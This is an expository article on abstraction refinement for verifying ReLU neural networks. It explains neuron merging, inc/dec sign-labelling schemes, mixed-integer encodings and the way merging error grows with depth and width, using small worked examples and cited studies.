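# How redundancy, width and training affect abstraction refinement for neural networks

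## What it means for abstraction to succeed on a neural network

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do, but it takes a lot of computation, and the amount that exact methods need grows steeply with the size of the network. Abstraction refinement is one way to reduce this computation. A tool merges neurons until the network is much smaller, tries to prove the property on the small network, and splits some of the merged neurons again if the proof fails. The method is common in model checking, the verification of hardware and software designs, and *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes its use on neural networks as recent.

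### The verification query and its cost

A feedforward network passes an input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result, z. The usual choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, a ReLU neuron is "on" and outputs z. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero.

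In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) define a verification query as a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. Verification determines whether any input satisfies P while its output satisfies Q. By convention Q describes the bad outcome, so any such input is a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. For simplicity they assume a single output y and a bad outcome of the form y > c. This assumption loses little generality because a few extra neurons can encode comparisons between several outputs. For example, ReLU(y₂ − y₁) is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds y₁. In the most common query, which concerns robustness, P lets every input value move by at most a perturbation radius δ from a given starting point, and Q is satisfied when a wrong class scores higher than the right one.

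The ReLUs make verification difficult. If we knew whether each neuron was on or off, the network would reduce to a linear function, and linear programming would settle the query quickly. With n undecided neurons, *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) puts the worst case at 2ⁿ linear subproblems. That is about a million for 20 neurons and a trillion for 40. Solvers try to avoid most of these cases. The algorithm of *Reluplex* (2017), an influential early solver, lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs them as it goes. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when it must, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many splits never become necessary. The worst case is still exponential, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out.

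Only unstable neurons count toward the exponent. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, call a ReLU neuron stable with respect to an input region if its sum never changes sign there, so that the neuron is always on or always off. A stable neuron has only one case to consider, so a network with 300 neurons, 280 of them stable, has an exponent of 20 rather than 300. Zhong and colleagues also show that deciding stability exactly is NP-hard, so tools use computed bounds instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, derives a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the bounds of the previous layer. Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable, but they cannot make an unstable neuron look stable.

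### The loop on a network of three neurons

An invented example is enough to show the whole procedure. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons:

- a = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)
- b = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂)
- c = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is y = a + b + c, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 7. (It holds: the largest possible value is 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.)

The first step is to build an over-approximation, a simpler network whose output is at least as large as the original's for every input in the region. If the over-approximation's output stays below 7, so does the original's. Here, increasing the value of any of the three neurons increases the output, so a tool can merge them into one by taking the largest incoming weight from each input and adding up the outgoing weights. The abstract network's output is 3 · ReLU(3x₁ + x₂).

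The solver then checks the abstract network and finds a violation at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the output is 12. The tool runs the same input through the original network and gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, well within the limit. The counterexample is spurious, a false alarm caused by the merging.

The tool must now undo some of the merging, and it uses the false alarm to choose where. For each original neuron, Elboher and colleagues multiply two differences from the merged neuron, one in an incoming weight and the other in the value on the spurious input. At the input (1, 1), the merged neuron has the value 4 and c has the value 0, while their weights on x₁ are 3 and −1. The product for c is 4 × 4 = 16. The largest products for a and b are 4 and 9, so the tool splits off c. The refined network has two hidden neurons instead of the original three and computes 2 · ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is 4 at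 (1, 1) and never more than 6. The second check succeeds, and the proof carries over to the original network.

If the limit had been 5, the solver might have returned the input (1, 0) in the first round. The abstract network outputs 9 on that input and the original network outputs 6, so the counterexample would have been genuine and the loop would have stopped immediately.

Real tools must also handle weights of mixed sign, so they first sort neurons by their effect on the output. In the scheme of Elboher and colleagues, this can quadruple the network before any merging starts. The initial merging can then go as far as the rules allow, or stop when one of a set of sample inputs breaks the property. During refinement, undoing steps in an arbitrary order can yield a network that no longer over-approximates the original, so Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, record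 which steps depend on which. As in the three-neuron example, abstraction raises the output and refinement brings it back towards the original value. In a worked example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the same input gives −6 on the original network, 6 on the abstract one and 1 after a partial refinement.

The refinement loop always ends if the underlying solver does. All merging happens before the first refinement, and each later step only undoes some of the finitely many merges. At worst the tool rebuilds the original network, where no counterexample can be spurious. Termination is a weak guarantee, because a loop that gets this far has run every failed check in addition to the direct check it was meant to replace. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) adds the practical condition that the loop must reach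 an answer before it restores the original network.

### Four sources of redundancy

Merging can work only if some of the network's neurons could be replaced by other neurons, or by a constant, with little or no change in the output. Such redundancy comes in four forms.

The simplest form of redundancy is two neurons in a layer that always output the same value. A tool can delete one and add its outgoing weights to those of the other without changing what the next layer receives. Two neurons agree on every possible input if they have the same incoming weights and the same bias. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser criterion. It runs sample inputs through the network and groups neurons whose values are close together. This finds many more candidates, but the agreement is only known to hold on the samples.

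A neuron may also be a linear combination of others. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, give an example with three hidden neurons and two outputs, in which the first neuron has outgoing weights (1, 2), the second (−1, 3) and the third (−2, 1). If the first neuron equals twice the second plus the third, it can be removed without changing the outputs by changing the second neuron's weights to (1, 7) and the third's to (−1, 3). A neuron whose incoming weights and bias are exactly double those of another outputs exactly double on every input. In general, though, a linear relation that holds before the ReLU may not hold after it, because ReLU(u + v) equals ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) only where u and v do not have opposite signs. Chau and colleagues remark that exact equality virtually never occurs in real networks, even on sampled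 inputs, so in practice the replacement is approximate and its error has to be bounded.

Stable neurons are exactly redundant, but only within a given input region. Zhong and colleagues delete the neurons that are always off there. Always-on neurons act as linear functions, so a layer needs only as many of them as there are neurons in the next layer. In their small example, with two inputs between −1 and 1, four of the five ReLUs are stable. One is always off and is deleted, and the other three are always on and are replaced by two. The reduced network gives the same output as the original throughout the region, so the reduction cannot cause false alarms. However, all n unstable neurons remain. Each subproblem is smaller, but the worst case is still 2ⁿ subproblems, at least for a solver that had already recognised the stable neurons as stable.

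The last form is the neuron that hardly varies over the region. Liu and colleagues freeze such a neuron at whichever end of its range makes the output larger, then fold the constant into the next layer's biases. In their example, a neuron ranges from 0 to 2. Freezing it at 2 raises the output on one test input from 5 to 7, whereas merging it with a dissimilar neighbour raises the output to 15. Ladner and Althoff remove whole groups of neurons whose ranges fit inside one narrow band, and add an interval to the next layer's biases that covers everything those neurons could have contributed. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two neurons fixed at 0 and a third between 0.09 and 0.11. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5, so the three together become a bias between −0.55 and −0.45.

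These forms overlap. An always-off neuron is constant, and if a layer has enough always-on neurons, some must be linear combinations of others. It is more useful to divide the forms by where the redundancy holds. Equal or proportional incoming weights depend only on the network, so they can be used for any query, whereas stability and near-constancy also depend on the region. A reduction based on stability or near-constancy remains valid on any smaller region inside the first, as Ladner and Althoff note, but not on a larger one. Shrinking the region never removes this kind of redundancy and may add to it, since stable neurons stay stable and no neuron's range widens. The same network can therefore have a lot of redundancy under one query and very little under another.

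### Five measures of success

Researchers report success in at least five ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

Accuracy-preserving reduction is the share of neurons that can be removed while accuracy on a test set stays nearly the same. Chau and colleagues compute this share as 1 − m/n, where n is the number of neurons before reduction and m is the number after. Ashok and colleagues allow accuracy to drop by at most one percentage point. This measure gives no guarantee for inputs outside the test set. Sound reduction is the same fraction, but with the requirement that a proof on the reduced network also holds for the original. Final abstract size is the number of neurons in the network on which the query was settled, after all refinement. It can exceed the size of the original because the preparatory step may enlarge the network. It is also usually averaged over solved queries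 only, which favors a tool that solves only the easy ones.

The remaining two measures are the number of queries solved within a time limit and the total time, which has to include every round of the loop. Elboher and colleagues compare median times over the queries that both tools solved, with a limit of 20 hours, whereas Liu and colleagues average over all queries and count each unsolved query as taking the full time limit.

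These can differ widely. In an invented digit classifier with one layer of 100 hidden neurons, 40 neurons are copies of 40 others, except that each copy has an extra weight of 10 on a corner pixel that is black (zero) in every test image. Merging each copy with its original changes no output on the test set, so the accuracy-preserving reduction is at least 40%.

Suppose a robustness query lets the corner pixel rise to 0.05, so that each copy can exceed its twin by 0.5. A sound merge must assume the larger value for both, and if every outgoing weight is 0.1, each merge can add as much as 0.05 to the abstract output. If the true worst case is 0.62 below the limit, and all these neurons are on at that point but not throughout the region, twelve merges add 0.60 and the proof succeeds, while a thirteenth causes a false alarm. The sound reduction from merging twins is therefore 12%, not 40%.

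A tool that starts from all forty merges has to undo 28 of them. The final abstract network has 88 neurons, a modest reduction, but if each round undoes one merge, the tool has called the solver 29 times. Abstraction saves time only if those calls take, on average, less than 1/29 as long as one call on the original network. Otherwise, under a strict time limit, the tool may fail to answer a query that the plain solver would have answered.

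The opposite case is just as easy to construct. In a compact network, removing any one neuron may lower accuracy on the test set as a whole. But within a tiny perturbation radius around a single image, the outputs of most of those neurons may barely change, so a tool can soundly freeze them.

### The test networks and the question

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of networks. The ACAS Xu networks, the case study in *Reluplex*, belong to a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system chooses among 45 networks according to its sensor readings. Each network has 5 inputs describing the position, speed and direction of an intruding aircraft relative to the system's own aircraft, 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 5 outputs that score the possible advice (a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict"). The system selects the advice with the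 lowest score. Some papers give the size of such a network as 300 neurons and others as 310, depending on whether they count inputs and outputs. Ashok and colleagues left these networks out of their experiments partly because they are small and have a fixed architecture, conjecturing that the benefits of abstraction show only in large networks.

Researchers can make image classifiers as wide or as deep as an experiment requires. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so its networks have 784 inputs and 10 outputs. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, so its networks have 3,072 inputs. Network sizes are usually written as the number of hidden layers followed by their width, so a 6×100 network has six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Liu and colleagues use a 2×256 network for MNIST and a 6×100 network for CIFAR-10,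 while Ashok and colleagues train MNIST networks from 6×50 to 6×1000.

Abstraction refinement shrinks some networks by more than half and others barely at all. The difference may depend on the number of duplicated neurons, the network's width and depth, the signs of its weights, the size of the input region in the query, or how the network was trained. If training matters, a practical question is whether developers could train a network from the start so that it abstracts well.

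## Theory: how weight signs limit which neurons can be merged

In the invented network above, increasing the value of any of the three neurons increased the output, so a tool could merge them freely. Most trained networks also have neurons that decrease the output as their values increase, and these limit which neurons can be merged.

A network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons p = ReLU(2x) and q = ReLU(x), and output y = p − q computes y = x, so its output reaches 1. If a tool merges p and q and adds their outgoing weights, as before, the merged neuron's outgoing weight is 1 + (−1) = 0. The abstract output is then 0 for every input, whatever the merged neuron's incoming weights are, and the tool would wrongly verify that y never exceeds 0.5.

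An over-approximation may replace a neuron's value only if the output increases or stays the same. The replacement for p must therefore be at least as large as p, and the replacement for q at most as large as q. A single value v can replace both only if p ≤ v ≤ q, which is impossible here for positive x because p is then larger than q. Exact duplicates can still be merged, since v can equal both, but they are too rare in real networks to help much.

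A single neuron can also raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. Suppose neuron h ranges from 0 to 2 and feeds two neurons with opposite effects on the output, y = ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1). As h rises from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1, but as h rises from 1 to 2, y falls back to 0, so neither raising nor lowering h is always safe. A tool has to separate the two effects before it can merge h with another neuron.

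### Copying neurons until each has one direction

Elboher and colleagues separate the effects by copying neurons. Each copy keeps the original's incoming weights, so it has the same value, and they divide the original's outgoing weights among the copies. The next layer receives the same sums as before, so the output stays the same for every input.

The first pass splits each hidden neuron into a "pos" copy, which keeps the positive outgoing weights, and a "neg" copy, which keeps the negative ones. This can double the network's size.

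The second pass sorts neurons by their effect on the output. A neuron is "inc" if raising its value never lowers the output, and "dec" if lowering its value never lowers the output. The output counts as inc, and the tool works backwards from it one layer at a time. It splits each pos neuron into a copy that feeds only inc neurons, which is inc, and a copy that feeds only dec neurons, which is dec. For a neg neuron, the labels are reversed. This pass can double the network again, so the total growth is at most a factor of 4, which would take an ACAS Xu network from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200.

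Two neurons can now merge if they are in the same hidden layer and share both labels. The merged neuron gets its weights as follows:

- Incoming weights: from each neuron in the previous layer, the larger of the two weights if the merged pair is inc, and the smaller if it is dec.
- Outgoing weights: to each neuron in the next layer, the sum of the two weights.

Elboher and colleagues set all biases to zero for simplicity. Liu and colleagues treat the bias like an incoming weight, taking the larger for inc neurons and the smaller for dec neurons.

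The rule is safe because adding the outgoing weights has the same effect as keeping both neurons and giving each of them the merged value. That value is at least as large as either original if both neurons are inc, and no larger than either if both are dec, so in both cases the change cannot lower the output. A tool can therefore repeat the step until the labels allow no more merges, which leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, however wide it was.

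The argument requires that the values multiplied by the weights are not negative, since only then does a larger weight give a larger sum. ReLU outputs are never negative, but the network's inputs may be. At x = −1, the neurons ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−3x) have the values 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The merge rule would replace them with 2·ReLU(−x), which is only 2. Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, have the same condition in their own merging method and meet it exactly by adding a layer that turns each input x into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x. This adds two ReLUs per input, or 1,568 for a network with 784 input pixels, so for bounded inputs they suggest rescaling to non-negative values instead.

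### The merge rule on three neurons

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule on a network with two non-negative inputs, no biases and three hidden neurons:

- v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), with outgoing weight 5
- v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), with outgoing weight 3
- v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), with outgoing weight 4

All the outgoing weights are positive, so all three neurons are pos and inc. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives incoming weights of max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1, and an outgoing weight of 5 + 3 = 8. Merging v₃ into the result leaves the incoming weights at 4 and −1 and raises the outgoing weight to 12. The network is now y = 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

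At the input (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the output is 5·1 + 3·4 + 4·2 = 25. The merged network gives 12·4 = 48, which is 23 too high. If the property required y to stay below 40, this input would be a false alarm, because the merged network would violate the property while the original satisfied it. With a limit of 50, both networks would satisfy the property at this input.

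The size of the over-estimate depends on which neurons the tool merges:

| Merged neurons | Abstract output | Value at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 25 |
| v₁ and v₃ | 9·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 30 |
| v₂ and v₃ | 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 33 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 40 |
| All three | 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) | 48 |

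One of the strategies that Elboher and colleagues propose finds the largest gap between the incoming weights of each pair of neurons, then merges the pair with the smallest result. The largest gap is 3 for v₁ and v₂, 2 for v₂ and v₃, and 1 for v₁ and v₃, so the tool merges v₁ and v₃ first, which is the best choice at this input.

Their refinement rule does less well when the tool starts from the fully merged network and splits neurons off. If (1, 0) is a false alarm, the rule gives v₁ a score of 9 and v₃ a score of 4. It gives v₂ a score of 0 because v₂ has the same weights as the merged neuron. The tool therefore splits off v₁, and the output drops to 33. Splitting off v₂ would have lowered it to 30, because the merged neuron's large weights come from v₂. In this small case, merging everything and then refining once gives a worse two-neuron network than merging a single well-chosen pair.

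### Two labels instead of four

Liu and colleagues drop the pos and neg labels in their tool NARv. They work backwards from the output, multiplying each of a neuron's outgoing weights by 1 if it leads to an inc neuron and by −1 if it leads to a dec neuron. Weights with a positive product go to an inc copy of the neuron, and those with a negative product go to a dec copy. No neuron needs more than two copies, so the network grows by a factor of at most 2.

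In their example, a neuron has outgoing weights of 2, 4 and −1, which lead to an inc, a dec and an inc neuron. The products are 2, −4 and −1, so the inc copy keeps the weight 2 and the dec copy keeps 4 and −1. The four-label scheme would need three copies here, because 4 and −1 differ in sign.

The inc and dec labels are enough because the safety argument does not depend on pos or neg. It requires only that raising either merged inc neuron cannot lower the output, or that lowering either merged dec neuron cannot, and the inc and dec labels guarantee this. They also prevent the cancellation that made the merge of p and q fail. An inc neuron has only positive weights to other inc neurons and only negative weights to dec neurons, so two inc neurons that feed the same neuron always do so with the same sign. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, by Elboher, Katz and Elazar Cohen,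 also states the condition for merging as a shared inc or dec type, without mentioning pos or neg.

The extra labels are a disadvantage. A neuron's pos-inc and neg-inc copies have identical incoming weights, so merging them would lose nothing, but the four-label rule forbids it. With two labels, an ACAS Xu network starts from at most 600 hidden neurons instead of 1,200, and full merging leaves at most two neurons per layer instead of four.

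Even splitting a neuron into only two copies loses some precision later. The copies start out equal, but abstraction can only raise the inc copy and lower the dec copy. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1). If a tool freezes the inc copy of h at its maximum of 2 and the dec copy at its minimum of 0, the abstract output is 2, although the true maximum is 1. The output is too high because the abstract network no longer requires the two copies to be equal.

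Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, analyse this loss for functions written as one increasing function minus another. Their example is the same function of h, whose true range is 0 to 1. Treating the two parts separately gives −2 to 2, while a better split, min(h, 1) − max(h − 1, 0), gives −1 to 1. No split gives a narrower range, because they prove that the computed range is at least as wide as the function's total rise plus its total fall, which is 1 + 1 = 2 here. So the way a network's function is split into rising and falling parts affects the loss, but some loss is unavoidable with this method when the function both rises and falls.

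### How often a neuron needs a second copy

How much of a network has to be copied under the two-label scheme? Suppose a neuron has m outgoing weights, none of them zero, whose signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose also that each neuron it feeds has a single label. Each product of weight and label is then positive with probability 1/2. The neuron escapes copying if all m products are positive or all m are negative, so the probability is

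2 · (1/2)ᵐ = 2^(1−m).

This probability is 1/2 for two outgoing weights, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. For 50, the width of an ACAS Xu layer, it is about 2 in 10¹⁵.

The last hidden layer is an exception if it feeds a single output. Each of its neurons then has only one outgoing weight, whose sign determines the neuron's label, so m = 1 and the probability is 1. The exception also covers a comparison between two classes, since a tool can treat the difference between their scores as the output. If a query combines several comparisons, the last hidden layer feeds several neurons and the exception no longer applies, but a tool can run a separate query for each rival class instead.

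The formula applies only to the layer just before the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, a neuron must split if any neuron it feeds has split. The inc and dec copies have the same incoming weights, so the earlier neuron connects to both with the same weight and has opposite effects on the output through the two copies. In general, a neuron can remain unsplit only if all its paths to the output have the same sign, where the sign of a path is the product of the signs of its weights. In a fully connected 6×50 network with random signs, the last hidden layer stays at 50 neurons and the other five almost certainly double, for a total of 550.

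Trained weights are not equally likely to be positive or negative, but a moderate preference for one sign hardly helps. If each product is positive with probability s, the neuron escapes with probability sᵐ + (1 − s)ᵐ. For 50 outgoing weights, this is about 0.5% at s = 0.9 and about 60% at s = 0.99. The layers before this one would need all 50 of its neurons to escape, and even at s = 0.99 the chance of that is about one in 80 billion. Missing connections help more, because weights of zero do not count towards m.

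A large reduction is still possible after copying, but it requires more redundancy in the network. Suppose a layer consists of groups of k nearly identical neurons, and every neuron has mixed effects on the output. The two-label scheme turns each group into k inc copies and k dec copies, which merge into two neurons. This reduces groups of ten by 80%, whereas merging without regard to sign would reduce them by 90%. Groups of four shrink by 50%, and pairs do not shrink at all, because their four copies merge back into two neurons. With four labels, a group can need four neurons after merging, so even groups of four may not shrink.

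Some methods avoid sorting neurons by sign. In one by Prabhakar and Afzal, as Manino and colleagues describe it, every neuron carries a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value, so a merged neuron can bound the neurons it replaces from both below and above. This doubles the number of values per neuron, and the result is no longer an ordinary network. The scheme of Elboher and colleagues produces an abstract network that is itself a neural network, which Manino and colleagues count as an advantage because existing verification tools can handle it. On a small test network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, Manino and colleagues found that both methods gave very loose bounds, so avoiding the sign rule did not by itself make the abstraction precise.

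### What consistent signs would gain

The best case for merging is a network in which all weights after the first hidden layer are positive or zero. Every hidden neuron is then inc, so no neuron needs a second copy, and any two neurons in the same layer can merge. The weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer can have any sign, because the tool does not merge inputs.

If those first weights are also non-negative, the usual robustness query needs no abstraction. Raising any input can then never lower the output, so the output is largest where every input is at its maximum, and evaluating the network at that point answers the query. Fingerhut and colleagues build networks as the difference of two such subnetworks and obtain a lower and an upper bound from two forward passes.

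A network like this is limited in what it can compute. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) points out that a ReLU network with non-negative weights always computes a convex function and may approximate some increasing functions arbitrarily badly. For example, it cannot compute min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) likewise finds that the restriction severely limits which increasing functions a ReLU network can express. The function is still convex if first-layer weights can have any sign, so the inputs on which y stays within its limit would still form a convex set, with no dents or separate parts.

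A weaker condition is enough for merging, namely that all paths from each hidden neuron to the output agree in sign. Equivalently, each hidden neuron can be labelled inc or dec so that weights are positive between neurons with the same label and negative between neurons with different labels. A network with this pattern can compute anything an ordinary ReLU network can, because Liu and colleagues' preparation converts any network to this form with at most twice as many neurons. Developers who imposed the pattern from the start would therefore gain only if training reached the required accuracy with less than twice the usual width. Training experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

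Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the pattern, even when the function is simple. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains networks whose output provably never falls as certain inputs rise. If every path from those inputs to the output has a positive product of weights, the signs alone are enough to prove this property. But the trained networks tended to contain negative paths too, so the proof needed a solver. A merging tool would have to copy any neuron whose paths to the output differ in sign, even though the network as a whole is monotonic in those inputs.

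### Why exact solvers favour balanced signs

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) seems to support the opposite recommendation. It studies exact solvers based on mixed-integer programming, which describe a network using linear conditions and binary (0 or 1) variables. The standard encoding gives each unstable neuron one binary variable for whether it is on or off, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Xu and colleagues show that some of these variables are unnecessary, and that the signs of the weights determine which.

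An unstable neuron in the last hidden layer has value a = ReLU(z). This equation can be relaxed to two linear conditions, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, which allow a to be too large but never too small. When the solver minimises the output and a has a positive outgoing weight, it lowers a to the larger of 0 and z, which is exactly ReLU(z), so no binary variable is needed. If the weight is negative, minimising raises a above its true value, and the encoding needs a binary variable to prevent this. The two cases swap when the solver maximises the output. Xu and colleagues derive this by writing ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2 and working out when a linear program can handle the absolute value.

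Let N₊ be the number of unstable neurons in the last hidden layer with positive weights to the output, and N₋ the number with negative weights. For this layer, the lower bound on the output needs N₋ binary variables and the upper bound needs N₊. The standard encoding needs N₊ + N₋ for each bound, so the total for the two bounds falls by half. Earlier layers don't generally allow this saving, because their values enter the equations of later layers, where an error in either direction may matter. To extend the saving to earlier layers, Xu and colleagues' verifier computes bounds one layer at a time and treats each layer in turn as the last.

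They model the worst-case number of combinations for the two bounds together as 2^N₊ + 2^N₋. For a fixed number of unstable neurons, this is smallest when N₊ and N₋ are equal or differ by one. With 20 unstable neurons, an even split gives 2,048 combinations, a split of 15 and 5 gives 32,800, and 20 neurons of the same sign give 1,048,577. Moving one neuron from the larger group to the smaller halves the larger term and only doubles the smaller one, so the total falls until the groups are about equal.

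This is a theorem about the worst case, and Xu and colleagues state that they have no empirical evidence that networks with balanced signs are easier to verify. They tested the encoding on ten image classifiers, where it reduced the average time of completed queries by 10.0% to 34.4% compared with the standard encoding. But both encodings ran on the same networks, so the experiment did not measure the effect of changing the signs.

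The theorem also assumes that both bounds are needed. Checking only whether y can exceed a limit requires just the upper bound, and the work for the last hidden layer is then 2^N₊. This is smallest when unstable neurons have no positive outgoing weights. Balancing positive and negative weights is best when both bounds are needed, as they are for hidden neurons, where the two bounds together show whether a neuron is stable.

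### How one network can satisfy both

The two results use weight signs for different purposes. Merging reduces the number of neurons, and signs matter because merged neurons share one value and so must push the output in the same direction. The solver of Xu and colleagues doesn't merge neurons, but signs determine which on-or-off choices it can leave to a linear program. All-positive weights are ideal for merging but are the worst case for this solver, because every unstable neuron in the last hidden layer then needs a binary variable for the upper bound.

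A network can nevertheless suit both methods. Suppose half the neurons in each hidden layer are inc and half are dec, with positive weights between neurons with the same label and negative weights between neurons with different labels. All the paths from a given neuron to the output then agree in sign, so no neuron needs a second copy. Still, every neuron after the first hidden layer, including the output, receives equal numbers of positive and negative weights. If the unstable neurons are also evenly divided between the two labels, the network has the balance that Xu and colleagues recommend. This limits merging only slightly, since a fully merged layer has two neurons instead of one.

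The two methods could also work together on a single query. When a tool needs only an upper bound, the dec neurons in the last hidden layer require no binary variables under the encoding of Xu and colleagues. Merging them would make the abstract network less precise without reducing the number of combinations to try, so a tool that used this encoding would do better to merge only the inc neurons in that layer. Xu and colleagues did not test this approach, as they did not merge neurons in their experiments.

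## Theory: how merging error grows with width, depth and weight size

The sign rules determine which neurons a tool may merge, but not how much error a merge adds. A proof on the merged network succeeds only if the error from merging is smaller than the query's margin, the distance between the true worst output and the limit.

Suppose a merge raises a neuron's value by 0.1, and the neuron feeds two others with weights 2 and −1. Their input sums change by 0.2 and −0.1. The ReLU cannot enlarge these changes, because two sums that differ by d give outputs that differ by at most d. If these two neurons have outgoing weights of 1 and 3, the network's output changes by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 when both are on, by 0.2 when only the first is on, and by −0.3 when only the second is on.

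A tool that does not track these cases has to add the absolute values, which gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. This bound is safe but loose, since the largest possible change is 0.3. The looseness accumulates with more layers and more merges.

### Adding up the errors layer by layer

When Ashok and colleagues merge a group of neurons, they keep one as the representative and delete the rest. For each layer, let err be the list of errors in the neurons' values, W the matrix of weights to the next layer, and ε the list of distances between the next layer's neurons and their representatives. Ashok and colleagues prove that

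|err in the next layer| ≤ |W · err| + ε.

The first term is the error that arrives from earlier layers, and the second is the error that merging adds in the new layer. Applying the formula repeatedly bounds the output error.

Tools usually have only a bound on the size of each error, so they must apply this formula with the absolute values of the weights, as in the 0.5 above. A second theorem in the same paper, for inputs that move by δ, adds the term |W_L ⋯ W₁ · δ|, in which positive and negative weights can cancel. For the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), this term is zero, even though y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. With absolute weights the term would be 2, which safely bounds the change. Ashok and colleagues warn that even without this correction, the bounds may be too coarse to be useful.

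Chau and colleagues summarise the whole calculation in one formula. Their method replaces a neuron by a linear combination of others, and for ReLU networks the output error is at most

b · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(L−2)) = b(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a), with a = ‖W‖ + η and b = ‖W‖ε.

L is the number of layers, including input and output, ε is the largest error in any single replacement, and ‖W‖ measures the total weight between layers. The bound needs η because the remaining neurons take over the outgoing weights of the deleted ones, which amplifies any error they already have. For the bound to hold in every case, ‖W‖ should be the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron, and η should also add absolute values. In the published definition of η, coefficients of 1 and −1 cancel, but with those coefficients, errors of 0.1 and −0.1 in the two neurons would add up to 0.2.

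How much the bound grows with depth depends on a. With ε = 0.001, ‖W‖ = 2 and η = 1, a is 3 and b is 0.002, so the bound is 0.08 for three hidden layers and 2.19 for six. If a is 0.5, the bound never exceeds 2b, however deep the network is. Width does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through ‖W‖, since a neuron in a wider network has more incoming weights.

### Comparing weights instead of values

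Both of these bounds start from the neurons' values on sample inputs, whereas *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) compares weights and biases. A bisimulation matches two systems step by step, so that equal states lead to equal states. For a neural network, it groups the neurons in each layer. Two neurons in a group must have the same activation function and bias, and must receive the same total weight from each group in the previous layer. The individual weights can differ. If two neurons always have equal values, giving them weights 1 and 3 produces the same sum as giving them weights 2 and 2.

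Merging the groups of an exact bisimulation leaves the output unchanged on every input, but few networks have large groups of this kind. Prabhakar therefore also allows biases and total weights within a group to differ by a tolerance τ. For ReLU networks, the error after one layer is then at most

(width × largest weight) × previous error + (number of groups × largest value + 1) × τ,

where the width, number of groups and largest value are those of the previous layer. The second term can be large even for very similar neurons. If two neurons each receive 784 pixels between 0 and 1, and their weights and biases differ by up to 0.001, their sums can differ by 0.785.

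Over k layers, the bound is b((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1), where a is the maximum layer width times the largest weight and b is the error that the tolerance adds in one layer. The factor of 2 appears because two neurons each within some distance of a merged value can be twice that distance apart. The published theorem has (2/a)^k, which Chau and colleagues take to be a typo for (2a)^k.

Multiplying the width by the largest weight is cruder than adding up the actual weights. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, both methods give 10. If one of those weights is 0.5, the sum rises to 10.4 and the product to 50. Even in the first case, with six hidden layers, Prabhakar's formula multiplies b by about 67 million. The formula of Chau and colleagues multiplies its own b by about 1.1 million, even with η set to zero. They call their bound "still not very practical".

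A comparison of weights also covers inputs that nobody has sampled. Prabhakar's bound applies to any input, although it grows with the size of the input and with the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change. The bound uses this constant to estimate the largest value in each layer, but the estimate leaves out the biases. Computed bounds on the neurons' values over the query's region would be safer.

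### What sample inputs can guarantee

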